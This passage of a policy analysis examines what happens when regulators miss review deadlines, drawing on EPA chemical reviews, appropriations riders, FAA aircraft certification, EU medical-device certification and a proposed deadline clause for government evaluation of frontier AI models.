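The new rule took effect the day the president signed it, with 334 notices under review. EPA treated all of them as newly filed, which restarted their clocks. Ninety days later, 43 were no longer under review. EPA had cleared 22 chemicals and found 13 notices incomplete or invalid, and companies had withdrawn eight. Companies had asked EPA to suspend the 90-day period for all of the remaining 291.

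### Reviews after the change

Reviews became much slower. GAO measured the calendar time taken to review the main type of notice, and EPA publishes the number of notices of all types and the outcome of each review.

| Year | Notices received | Reviews finished within 90 days | Findings that restricted or barred the chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 7% | 78% |
| 2018 | 413 | 3% | 78% |
| 2019 | 202 | 14% | 23% |
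| 2020 | 194 | 8% | 34% |
| 2021 | 237 | 6% | 42% |
| 2022 | 229 | 0% (to May) | 71% |
| 2023 | 200 | no figure | 81% |
| 2024 | 192 | no figure | 78% |

(The review times are for calendar years and the other columns for financial years.)

GAO also reports that EPA finished 66% of reviews within 90 days in 2016, but that figure is misleading. It covers only the six months after the law changed, when no review under the new law could yet have lasted much longer than six months. In May 2022, a tenth of the notices EPA received in 2018 were still under review.

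The backlog grew at first, reaching about 600 submissions in January 2017, according to a law firm's note, *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*. EPA credited a later reduction partly to reviewing similar chemicals in groups. But on 1 April 2025 the agency still had 427 notices open, more than in June 2016, even though companies were filing less than a third as many.

Dividing open notices by notices per year (Little's law) gives a rough estimate of an applicant's average wait. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* shows about 660 notices a year between 2013 and 2015. With 334 open, the average notice would have taken about six months. With 427 open and the 2024 rate of 192 a year, the average would be more than two years. That includes time spent waiting for companies, since 136 of the 427 cases needed a company to send information or sign an order.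 If only the 291 cases with EPA are counted, the average is still about a year and a half.

Restrictions also became more common. EPA issued 98 consent orders, which are negotiated restrictions on a chemical, in the three financial years from 2013 to 2015, or about one for every 19 premanufacture notices, the main type of notice. In 2017 alone, it allowed 271 chemicals onto the market with restrictions. Withdrawals rose too. Before the change, companies withdrew about 9% of premanufacture notices in the face of EPA action. From 2016 to April 2025, withdrawals made up 21% of all completed cases, although that figure may include withdrawals for other reasons.

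EPA estimates that having to make a finding on every notice multiplied its workload about fivefold, but staffing barely changed. Its chemicals office, which also reviews chemicals already in use, had the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, when it thought it needed 374. In June 2022 the division for new chemicals had only two specialists in human health risks, according to GAO, and every full review needed their work. An AI agency with a single virologist could face the same kind of bottleneck.

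EPA blamed the delays mainly on a lack of money and staff. GAO agreed that this mattered but also faulted the agency's planning. Congress had let the office hire up to 25 scientists outside the normal civil service rules from 2022, but the office hired none that year. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that the division didn't follow most recommended practices for managing a programme. Incomplete applications also caused delays, because reviewers often have to redo their assessments when new information arrives. EPA completed 258 risk assessments between October 2024 and March 2025, and 80 of them were rework of this kind.

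### How much the default explains

The Lautenberg Act reversed the default and also raised the standard for approval. EPA now has to consider "reasonably foreseen" uses as well as intended ones, and it has to consider especially vulnerable people. A lack of information is now sufficient grounds for restricting a chemical. In September 2016, EPA was planning restrictions on 199 of the 334 inherited chemicals. For 43 of them, the only concern was foreseeable uses that the company hadn't proposed. These changes would have meant more restrictions and longer reviews even if silence had still counted as permission.

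The table gives another reason to doubt that the default caused all the restrictions. Their share fell from 78% in 2018 to 23% in 2019 and later rose again, while the default stayed the same. EPA had changed its policy so that, for a time, it cleared many chemicals for their intended use and relied on separate rules to cover other uses, until a new administration ended that practice in 2021.

The default explains why a staff shortage had different effects before and after 2016. Under the old law, EPA could keep the queue short by dropping cases, and the law allowed those chemicals onto the market by default. After 2016, a chemical stayed off the market until EPA finished its review, so the same shortage produced a backlog.

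Far fewer new chemicals reached production. Companies must tell EPA when they start making one, and these reports fell from about 355 a year in 2013–15 to about 109 a year in 2022–24. In both periods the number of reports was slightly more than half the number of notices filed, so the fall came mostly from companies filing fewer notices. Delay may have deterred them, but the cost may have too. *Tracking Progress* (2023), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby group, reports that filings fell by about half after the fee rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, though they had already dropped by about a third before the increase. A fee of that size wouldn't deter a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

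It is harder to tell whether the public is safer. An environmental group told GAO that speed is the wrong measure for a law meant to ensure a thorough review. Industry representatives said new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so delays prolong exposure to the old ones. Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report had experienced delays, and six said the delays gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage. GAO chose the 19 to illustrate a range of experiences, so their answers don't show how common these problems are.

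A House draft bill from January 2026 would make it harder for EPA to ask for more review time (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). At a March hearing, a supporter of the Senate's draft said it would match the length of each review to the chemical's complexity and risk (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2026). Familiar chemicals would then get faster decisions than novel ones.

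### How agencies stop the clock

An agency that can't meet a deadline can often avoid triggering it. EPA's 90-day review period, for example, begins only after staff have checked that a notice is complete. EPA rejected 157 notices as invalid or incomplete between June 2016 and April 2025, about 6% of those it handled, so these rejections weren't the main source of delay.

Lawmakers can limit an agency's ability to delay a deadline by calling an application incomplete. Under the FCC's rules for changes to masts, a local government has 30 days to declare an application incomplete and must list what is missing. It can't add to the list later. For state water certifications, a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the one-year deadline runs from when the state receives the request, whether or not the state considers it complete.

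Pausing the clock has mattered far more at EPA. Its regulations let a company suspend the review period for its own submission, and EPA obtained suspensions in almost all the cases that ran past 90 days, so it doesn't count those deadlines as missed. It found only 22 reviews between June 2016 and July 2022 that ran over without a suspension, most by a week or less, and attributed them to data-entry errors. If suspended days are counted, EPA usually took longer than 90 days in more than 90% of reviews.

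EPA can formally extend a review by up to 90 days for good cause, but it has to publish its reasons, and the company can challenge them in court. According to GAO, EPA had done this only once since 2016, after a government shutdown. A voluntary suspension avoids these formalities and the risk of having to refund the fee, because it "simply 'pauses' the review period", as the National Law Review put it.

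Companies agree to these suspensions because EPA could otherwise impose strict conditions based on the information it has, or find that information insufficient and demand tests. This gave the agency leverage even when its silence meant permission. On the day the law changed, companies had suspended the clock for 199 of the 334 pending notices.

Merging companies sometimes withdraw their notification and file it again, which gives the government another 30 days and may spare them a second request. They also sign agreements not to complete a deal before a certain date. As with EPA's suspensions, applicants give the agency more time because it could otherwise make the process harder for them. But the delay can also affect people who never agreed to it, as it did in the Klamath case, where PacifiCorp and the states were content to wait.

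An agency can also refuse an application because it hasn't had time to clear it. EPA's programme for low-volume chemicals offers some evidence of this. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for an exemption from the full review. Until January 2025, it could treat the exemption as approved if EPA took no action within 30 days. For several years before that, EPA's full review had the opposite default, so silence did not count as approval.

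EPA refused 14% of the exemption applications it completed between 2016 and April 2025. In full reviews, it barred only 1% of chemicals, at least until the company supplied more information. The refusals were concentrated in a few years. EPA refused none in 2019 and 119 of 304 in 2022, when the division had two health specialists. EPA may plausibly have refused applications as a precaution, but it had also announced in 2021 that it expected to refuse exemptions for "forever chemicals", which break down very slowly. A refused exemption is also milder than a ban, because the company can still apply for a full review.

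### OpenAI's deadline clause

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. The law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, within a time limit set by statute. If CAISI didn't finish in time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint doesn't propose a length for the time limit.

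CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan even if it finished on time. It would test the model and recommend safeguards. The company would decide what to do, but it would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would therefore not get a warning, and the company would have one less reason to fix the problem before release.

OpenAI wants a time limit partly to protect iterative deployment, its practice of releasing a series of improved models and learning from how people use each one. It also wants the law to specify which updates need a new evaluation. It argues more broadly that oversight should draw on several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper", so companies could have outside testers examine a model before or during CAISI's review.

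The blueprint partly anticipates that CAISI could be understaffed. The evaluations would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and Congress would have to provide staff and money to match new duties. But CAISI may have enough evaluators when the law takes effect and too few two years later, if its budget falls or companies release more models.

In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the commentator Mowshowitz thought it would be hard to argue against an evaluation with a time limit and no power to block, because it would barely slow companies down. He also expected the government to act on a sufficiently alarming result, whether or not the law gave it specific authority. He may be right, but the government could act on a result only if CAISI had produced one.

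The Institute for Security and Technology criticized the deadline clause in a commentary on the blueprint two weeks later. It objected that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". The more models CAISI has to test with the same staff, the more of them it will fail to test in time. OpenAI's other safeguards, disclosure and legal liability, wouldn't fill the gap for the most serious risks, since a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. The institute accepts that there is a legitimate case against giving one government office a veto over releases, but it thinks that withholding the veto removes the system's only hard stop. It recommends either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or choosing a different default, such as a time-limited extension.

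Suppose the clause applied to the agency from the queueing examples, which receives 24 applications a year and whose reviews average four weeks. A company could release its model if no team had started the review within four weeks of filing. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the team to finish. The table gives the share of models that would go untested, with and without a four-week extension of that limit.

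| Review teams | Untested with a four-week limit | Untested with a four-week extension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |

Losing the third team made the average wait far longer when there was no time limit. With the limit, no company waits more than four weeks for a review to start, but losing a team raises the number of untested models from about one a year to nearly five.

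The extension helps an agency with roughly enough staff when several applications arrive at once, but it does little for an agency that is far too small. One team can complete only 13 reviews a year, so at least 11 of the 24 models would go untested however long the extension lasted. The institute's proposal would therefore work best alongside its other recommendation, adequate funding.

CAISI would also have trouble gaining time in the ways other agencies have. Chemical companies agree to suspend the clock because EPA can restrict their products. A company free to release its model on day 31 would have much less reason to give CAISI another month, though it might to protect its reputation or stay on good terms with the government. CAISI would also have no power to refuse, even as a precaution.

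If silence meant permission, companies might learn to benefit from the queue. A company could file several versions at once, or file just after its rivals, and expect some models to escape testing. It could also be slow to give evaluators working access while the clock ran. The chemicals law partly addresses this with an exception for applicants who cause the delay. An AI law could similarly stop the clock until evaluators had the access they needed, although an understaffed agency would then be tempted to keep finding fault with that access.

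### Comparing the defaults

The table shows what each default would mean for a frontier model if the agency ran out of time.

| If the agency misses the deadline | Effect on the company | Effect on safety checks | Similar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company waits, with no penalty for the agency | Delay without a fixed limit | Every model gets a review | FDA drug approvals |
| The company waits and gets its fee back | Delay without a fixed limit | Every model gets a review | Chemicals since 2016 |
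| The company can sue for a decision | Delay until a court acts | The agency may decide in haste | New phone masts |
| The application counts as refused | The company can appeal or file again | No unreviewed release | Compensation claims against federal agencies |
| The company may release the model | Delay no longer than the deadline | Some models go untested | Chemicals before 2016, mergers, OpenAI's proposal |
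| The agency gets one extension, after which the company may release | Slightly longer delay, with a fixed limit | Fewer models go untested | The Institute for Security and Technology's proposal, if release follows the extension |

A fee refund would be a weak incentive for an AI agency. EPA has largely avoided refunds by getting companies to suspend the review period, and a company losing sales every week would hardly care about the fee. Deemed refusal would be more useful to the company if a court could examine the reasons for the delay, but the judge would still have no test results to consider.

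A law can set different defaults for different models. Section 6409 reserves deemed approval for changes so small that a city may not refuse them, while new masts have longer deadlines and no automatic grant under the FCC's rules. An AI law could let a company release a minor update if the agency missed its deadline, but require it to wait for a decision before releasing a new leading model. The agency would still need enough staff to check before the deadline that each update was minor.

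## Agencies stopped or weakened by withholding money

American agencies can spend only the money Congress gives them, and only for purposes Congress allows. Congress can therefore block approvals without changing the law that requires them. It usually does this with an appropriations rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to spend money on a named activity. An official who knowingly spends the money anyway commits a crime. Courts presume that spending laws leave other laws unchanged, so people still need the approval even though the agency is forbidden to process their applications.

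A rider expires with the spending law that contains it, usually after a year, so Congress has to keep renewing it. For a decade or more, Congress has renewed riders on gene-edited embryos, horse slaughter and the gun rights of people with criminal convictions.

### Trials of gene-edited embryos

In June 2015, two months after Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos, House members introduced a spending bill that would stop the FDA from evaluating research or treatments involving heritable changes to embryos (Reardon, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, 2015). A rider that became law that December forbade the agency to spend money "to review or approve" an application for a trial involving such changes (Cohen and Adashi, *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*, 2016).

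On its own, a ban on reviewing applications might have backfired, because a drug trial may start after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object, and the agency couldn't object to an application it wasn't allowed to read. The version Congress passed in November 2025 forbids the FDA even to acknowledge an application, which "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin. It also provides that the exemption a trial needs "may not go into effect". Neither rule depends on who pays for the review, so a company couldn't avoid them by funding its own.

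The rider's sponsor, Representative Robert Aderholt, said in 2019 that editing embryos had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences", Scientific American reported. By then a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited twins. Opponents of the rider answered that without it the FDA would review embryo-editing trials as it does other new treatments. A House panel led by Democrats dropped the rider that May, according to Science's *House Spending Panel Drops U.S. Ban On Gene-Edited Babies* (2019). The full Appropriations Committee restored it by voice vote on 4 June, Wagner reported in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. The House's spending bill for 2027 keeps it, according to Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (2026).

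Nobody can count the trials the rider has prevented, because the FDA is not allowed to acknowledge the applications. Many scientists also think embryo editing is not yet safe enough to try. The harm is clearer for "three-parent" IVF, which the rider also covers, according to Advisory Board (2019). This technique uses a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on a disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, and its fertility regulator decides each case separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births using it.

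American patients can seek the technique only abroad. Even before the rider, a New York clinic had arranged for a patient to have such an embryo transferred in Mexico, and a boy was born in 2016. In a 2017 letter, the FDA told the doctor's company to stop marketing the technique and explained that the agency could not accept an application to test it.

### Inspectors for horse slaughter

A government inspector must examine every horse before it enters a slaughterhouse that produces meat for sale. In 2005 three foreign-owned plants, two in Texas and one in Illinois, were slaughtering horses, mainly for human consumption abroad. Opponents of the slaughter had introduced bills to ban it outright in two successive Congresses, but none passed. They then won a rider that forbade the Department of Agriculture, from March 2006, "to pay the salaries or expenses of personnel" to inspect horses.

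Less than two weeks after the rider became law, the plants asked to pay for the inspections themselves. The department agreed, and its fee programme began on the day the rider took effect. A report by the legislators who had negotiated the final text supported the department's decision. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), they understood the rider to prohibit only the use of appropriations to pay inspectors, and they recognised that the department still had a duty to provide inspection.

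The Humane Society and others sued. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly (2007), in *Humane Soc. of US v. Johanns*, struck down the fee programme because the department had not considered its environmental effects. She did not decide whether charging the plants violated the rider, because she had dismissed that claim after finding that these plaintiffs were not entitled to bring it. The department could therefore have done an environmental review and tried again, but Congress prevented this by forbidding spending on the fee programme itself, starting in fiscal year 2008. The current rider also covers any "successor regulation".

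According to GAO's *Horse Welfare* (2011), the three plants closed in 2007 under state laws that courts had upheld. The federal rider then kept new plants from opening elsewhere. But nearly as many American horses went to slaughter as before, because dealers sent them to Canada and Mexico. Between 2006 and 2010, exports for slaughter to Canada rose by 148% and those to Mexico by 660%, bringing the combined total to nearly 138,000 horses in 2010. GAO estimated that the closures also cut the prices of low- and medium-priced horses by 8% to 21%.

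Congress dropped the rider in 2011, and a New Mexico company called Valley Meat applied for inspections that December. The company sued over the delay almost a year later and got its approval in June 2013, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Horse slaughter defunded again* (2014). Food Safety News (2014) reported that the department eventually approved three of the first five applicants, and that animal-welfare groups then sued it.

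In January 2014 President Obama signed a spending law that restored the rider. The same day, a New Mexico judge temporarily barred Valley Meat from slaughtering horses. No plant had slaughtered a horse in the two years that the rider was not in force. An agency that has stopped doing a job may take a long time to start again, which gives opponents time to find another way to block the work.

### Petitions to restore gun rights

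Americans convicted of a serious crime generally lose the right to own a gun. Under a 1968 law they can ask the government to restore it, and an official may grant the request if the applicant is unlikely to endanger the public. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) used to decide these petitions. Since 1992, Congress has forbidden ATF to use its appropriation "to investigate or act upon" them.

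The Department of Justice's *Withdrawing the Attorney General's Delegation of Authority* (2025) says the Senate committee behind the rider estimated that the petitions took about 40 person-years of work annually. The committee thought ATF should spend that time fighting violent crime, and it considered the decisions very difficult and subjective. A later House report said that too many felons had got their gun rights back and then committed crimes with guns. ATF may still consider petitions from corporations, but it has received none since 2018.

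Thomas Bean, a Texas gun dealer, lost his gun rights after he was convicted in Mexico of bringing ammunition into the country. ATF returned his petition to restore them because of the rider. He sued, and lower courts restored his rights, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *United States v. Bean* (2002). Under the 1968 law, as amended, a judge could review a petition only after the government had denied it. ATF had no money to act on petitions, so it had not denied Bean's, and other applicants could not get an approval or a denial to challenge in court either.

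Bean had also argued that the rider limited only ATF's budget, so the treasury secretary, who then oversaw ATF, could decide petitions himself. In its reply brief, the Department of Justice objected that the secretary couldn't, because he had delegated this power to ATF.

In March 2025 the attorney general removed this obstacle by withdrawing the delegation to ATF, which the Justice Department had taken over in 2003. The next month the attorney general restored the gun rights of ten people, including the actor Mel Gibson. A final rule in August 2026 established a regular process, run by the Office of the Pardon Attorney.

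In that rule, *Application for Relief from Disabilities Imposed by Federal Laws* (2026), the Department of Justice adopts much the same argument it had opposed in Bean's case. It points out that the rider is part of ATF's own account and covers only "the funds appropriated herein", while nearby riders apply to the whole department. It adds that Congress wanted to save ATF's resources, which the new process doesn't use.

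A gun-safety group objected that the new process violates the rider, as well as another rider that has barred ATF from transferring its functions to other agencies or departments since 1994. The department replies that deciding petitions was never ATF's own function, because the 1968 law, as amended, gives that power to the attorney general. The department has a good case on the wording, but its account of the purpose is less convincing. The House report also cited felons who used guns again, and moving the work to another office does not address that problem. Congress renewed the rider in January 2026, ten months after the attorney general had taken back the power, but did not extend it to the rest of the department.

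The rider blocked decisions on individual petitions for more than 32 years, and applicants may still wait a long time. The department expected about 1 million people to apply in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice Proposed Rule to Restore Firearms Rights* (2026). The department scheduled public applications to open on 4 November for the first 5,000 people, with 500 more places in January, according to its web page *Federal Firearm Rights Restoration*. Those places would cover about one in 180 of the expected applicants.

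### Research cannabis

Even without a rider, an agency can block approvals by doing nothing. Anyone who wants to grow cannabis for research in the United States must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). From 1968, the University of Mississippi was the only legal supplier under a government contract. Researchers complained that its cannabis was weak and of poor quality.

In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would register more growers of marijuana for research. More than 30 applied over the next three years, but the agency neither approved nor refused them. Although the DEA had enough staff to decide a few dozen applications, the Justice Department held them up. Its lawyers concluded in a secret 2018 opinion that the DEA's plan would violate a drug treaty unless the agency took control of the harvested crop.

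The Scottsdale Research Institute, an Arizona applicant, sued in June 2019. A 2015 law required the DEA to publish a notice within 90 days of accepting certain applications, and the institute had waited more than two years. The federal appeals court in Washington ordered the agency to respond to the lawsuit within 30 days. Shortly before that deadline, the DEA published a notice of the pending applications and promised new rules. It completed the rules in December 2020 and began approving growers in 2021, nearly five years after its original announcement.

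The lawsuit got the DEA to respond, but the agency took almost two more years to approve anyone. The institute still got much further than Bean did. The DEA could not give a judge a good reason for ignoring applications, whereas ATF could say that Congress had forbidden it to act. Valley Meat also sued over its delayed inspections while no rider was in force, and an approval followed in that case too.

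### The 2025 backlog in export licences

Export licensing at the Commerce Department fell behind in 2025, although nobody in Congress had set out to stop it. Companies need a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security before they can send certain technology abroad. In fiscal year 2023 the bureau handled about 38,000 applications in 38 days on average and refused only 2%. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, and an official described the backlog as the longest in more than 30 years. The bureau had lost experienced staff, but Reuters' sources also blamed its leadership for micromanagement and poor communication, so more staff alone might not have cleared the backlog.

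A presidential order requires officials to resolve each application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. If officials miss that deadline, the exporter doesn't automatically get a licence, so the turmoil delayed exports instead of freeing them from control.

Unlike smaller exporters, the largest companies could appeal over the bureau to the president. In July the government told Nvidia that it would allow sales of the H20, an AI chip, to China, but it had issued no licences by early August, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. The department began issuing them two days later. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. A frontier AI company stuck in a licensing queue would resemble Nvidia much more than Valley Meat, and a president could order officials to give its application priority even if the agency remained short of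 staff.

### Where companies don't need permission

The same kind of rider loosens regulation, rather than blocking an activity, when companies can act without approval. The November 2025 spending law that blocks embryo trials and horse inspections also forbids the FDA to spend money enforcing its produce-safety rule against growers of wine grapes, hops, almonds and pulse crops, or enforcing new record-keeping rules for certain foods before July 2028. Farmers and food companies don't need the FDA's permission to sell these products, so they can keep selling them while the rules go unenforced.

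The rider barring funds for horse inspections prevented slaughter in the United States, because a plant could not operate without an inspector. It also stopped officials from examining horses on their way to slaughter. Shippers had to certify that the animals were fit to travel, but they didn't need an inspector's approval before setting off. GAO found that the ban made the transport rules harder to enforce, and that many certificates came back without important information or not at all. The horses were also travelling much farther, because the nearest plants were now abroad.

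In *Structural Deregulation*, a 2021 *Harvard Law Review* article, the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs describe how presidents can weaken regulation by damaging the agencies responsible for it. A president can leave an agency's posts empty, run it without permanent leaders, sideline its experts, move its resources elsewhere, burden its staff with busywork or attack its reputation. Freeman and Jacobs call this structural deregulation and distinguish it from substantive deregulation, in which an agency repeals or loosens a particular rule.

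To repeal a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. A president can leave a hundred posts empty without doing any of this. Freeman and Jacobs argue that structural deregulation is therefore harder to notice and challenge, and that its effects can outlast the president. Even if the next administration restores a rule, it can't quickly replace the staff who knew how to enforce it.

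Moving an agency's headquarters can drive out staff without any layoffs. The first Trump administration moved the Bureau of Land Management's headquarters from Washington to Colorado and told more than 300 employees to relocate to western states. By January 2021, 287 had retired or found other jobs, and only 41 had moved.

Enforcement at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) fell as its staff shrank. Taxpayers file returns without prior approval, and the agency later audits a small share of them. In *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (2020), the Congressional Budget Office reported that the agency's enforcement staff had fallen by about 30% since 2010. Between 2010 and 2018, the share of individual returns the IRS examined fell by 46%, and the share of corporate returns by 37%.

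These figures don't prove that staff losses caused the whole decline, since the agency also took on new duties and chose which work to cut. But a decline is what one would expect when the default is permission. The agency kept accepting tax returns without waiting for auditors to review them, and it questioned fewer people about theirs.

Freeman and Jacobs's term fits some agencies better than others. Vacancies and budget trouble at CAISI loosen oversight of AI, because companies can release models without its approval. At the FDA, similar shortages can make regulation more restrictive, because a company must wait for approval to sell a new drug. The short delay to KalVista's drug after the 2025 staff cuts suggests this effect.

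### Why some blocks lasted

| Activity | What stopped approvals | Who wanted approval | Way round | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo editing | Rider against accepting applications | Some researchers and patients | Treatment abroad | Since December 2015 |
| Horse slaughter | Rider against paying inspectors | Three plants, later a few applicants | Fees until 2007, then export | 2006–2011 and since 2014 |
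| Restoring gun rights | Rider on ATF's budget | Individuals with convictions | Another office in the same department | 1992–2025 |
| Growing research cannabis | Inaction and a legal opinion | More than 30 growers | Lawsuit, then new rules | 2016–2021 |
| Technology exports | Staff losses and poor management | Thousands of companies | Appeal to the president, for a few | At least several months in 2025 |

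All five blocks worked only because a law made the applicant wait. For embryo trials, the rider that withheld the money also had to impose that requirement.

The three longest blocks were also backed by explicit laws. A rider gives an agency a defence in court that it would lack if it were only short-staffed or reluctant. The rider also stays in force until someone removes it, because each year's spending bill usually starts from the text of the last one. When a House panel dropped the embryo rider in 2019, the decision was reversed within two weeks. But a rider's text is public, so opponents know which clause to attack and can search it for gaps, as the horse plants did.

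The riders were easier to renew when applicants were weak or divided. Three foreign-owned horse slaughter plants had little political support. Owners of cheap horses also lost money, but they could still sell them for slaughter abroad. Scientists disagreed about whether anyone should edit embryos, and people with felony convictions had few defenders in Congress. The gun lobby is a partial exception. It is powerful and wanted petitions to resume, but the rider survived for decades, including years when Republicans controlled both houses. A strong lobby may not be enough if it has other priorities. Exporters had much more support, since many large companies wanted the licences and the government generally wanted to grant them.

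The government got around the gun-rights block by finding a substitute approver. The 1968 law, as amended, gave the approval power to the attorney general, and the rider restricted only the bureau that had been using it. The embryo rider is harder to get around because an application counts as never having reached the secretary of health, who oversees the FDA, so the secretary could not accept it and pass it to another office. The horse rider is also harder to get around because it covers all the money in the agriculture spending law, whichever office employs the inspectors.

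The wording would matter just as much for AI. If a licensing law gave the commerce secretary the power to approve models, a rider on CAISI's budget alone would not stop the secretary from assigning the reviews to another part of the department.

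## Passing the review to companies and private assessors

An agency that can't hire enough reviewers can delegate reviews to outsiders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of the certification of new aircraft to the manufacturers' employees. The European Union leaves the review of medical devices to private firms that the device makers choose and pay. Most American proposals for frontier AI also rely on private evaluators. Delegation shortens the queue only if the outsiders have spare capacity, and the agency still needs people who can tell whether the outsiders did the work properly.

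### How aircraft makers certify for the FAA

An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. Federal law has let the agency delegate this work since 1958, and in 1993 GAO reported that manufacturers' employees did up to 95% of it. The FAA delegates mainly because it doesn't have enough staff. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The manufacturers' engineers also tend to know a new design better than anyone in government.

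The present system dates from 2005. A manufacturer applies to become an authorised organisation, and the FAA checks the manufacturer's experience and approves a manual setting out what the manufacturer may certify and how. The company then picks employees, who stay on its payroll, to act for the FAA. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with FAA staff.

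When a company wants to certify a new aircraft, it agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply and writes plans showing how it will prove that the design meets them. The FAA decides which of these plans to check itself and which to leave to the company's authorised employees. These employees review the drawings and analyses, watch the tests and record whether the design complies. The FAA then issues the certificate, relying largely on their findings.

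### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

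The FAA first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 staff in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency, or more than 30 each. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to assess it independently. The reviewers recommended checking whether the office had enough experienced specialists for the amount of work Boeing was doing.

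Boeing made MCAS much more powerful after flight tests in 2016, but key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. Boeing was partly responsible for this, admitting in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need. A larger FAA office would have had more chances to notice the change, but an office of any size could still miss facts that a company hides.

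The authorised employees were also under pressure. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the crashes cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Government reviewers faced pressure too. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

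A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep it. The FAA had delegated most of its certification work for decades, during which flying became much safer. A stronger criticism than blaming delegation itself is that the agency delegated so much that it could no longer judge which work it needed to keep.

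### The 2020 reform and its effects

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new employee a company wants to authorise, and it assigns its own advisers to these employees. The Act forbids managers to interfere with the employees' work. Before the FAA delegates a critical design feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Approving employees, advising them and checking assumptions all take staff time, so the reform gave the FAA back some of the work that delegation had removed.

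The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that each finished 737 MAX needs before delivery in 2019. It let Boeing resume in September 2025, but only in alternate weeks. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its authorised unit in a way that made retaliation less likely, though still possible.

Certification has become slower, although the reform is only one likely cause. Boeing expected to deliver the smallest version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, in 2019, but the FAA had not certified it by the end of 2025. A problem with the engines' anti-icing system accounts for part of the delay. The 2020 Act gave Boeing until December 2022 to certify its remaining MAX versions without fitting a modern crew-alerting system. When it became clear that the MAX 7 and MAX 10 would miss that date, Congress removed the deadline and required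 other safety improvements instead.

### Europe's queue for medical devices

A pacemaker or hip implant can't go on sale in the European Union until a notified body has certified it. Notified bodies are mostly private companies that a national government has authorised to review devices. The manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees.

This arrangement had serious weaknesses. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years before regulators found out in 2010. Its notified body had visited the factory, but the EU's highest court later held that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices themselves. In 2012 undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on one recalled for safety reasons, and found a notified body willing to approve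 it.

The EU responded with a stricter law in 2017. It required better clinical evidence, moved some devices into higher-risk classes and made every notified body qualify again. Manufacturers also had to get new certificates for devices already on sale. The law increased the work while cutting the number of firms allowed to do it. About 80 notified bodies had existed in the early 2010s. The first one qualified under the new law in January 2019, 20 months after the law was adopted.

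| Date | Notified bodies qualified under the new law | Change to the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | None | New rules to apply from May 2020, and old certificates to end by May 2024 |
| April 2020 | About a dozen | Start postponed to May 2021 because of Covid |
| January 2023 | 36 | Commission proposes more time for old certificates |
| March 2023 | Slightly more | Old certificates extended to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for others |
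| End of 2024 | About 50 | No further change for these devices |

By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Almost 23,000 old certificates were still valid, and the notified bodies expected to issue only about 7,000 new ones by the May 2024 deadline. Reviews commonly took 13 to 18 months, which the industry's trade association said was about twice as long as before. The notified bodies replied that many manufacturers had applied late or sent incomplete files.

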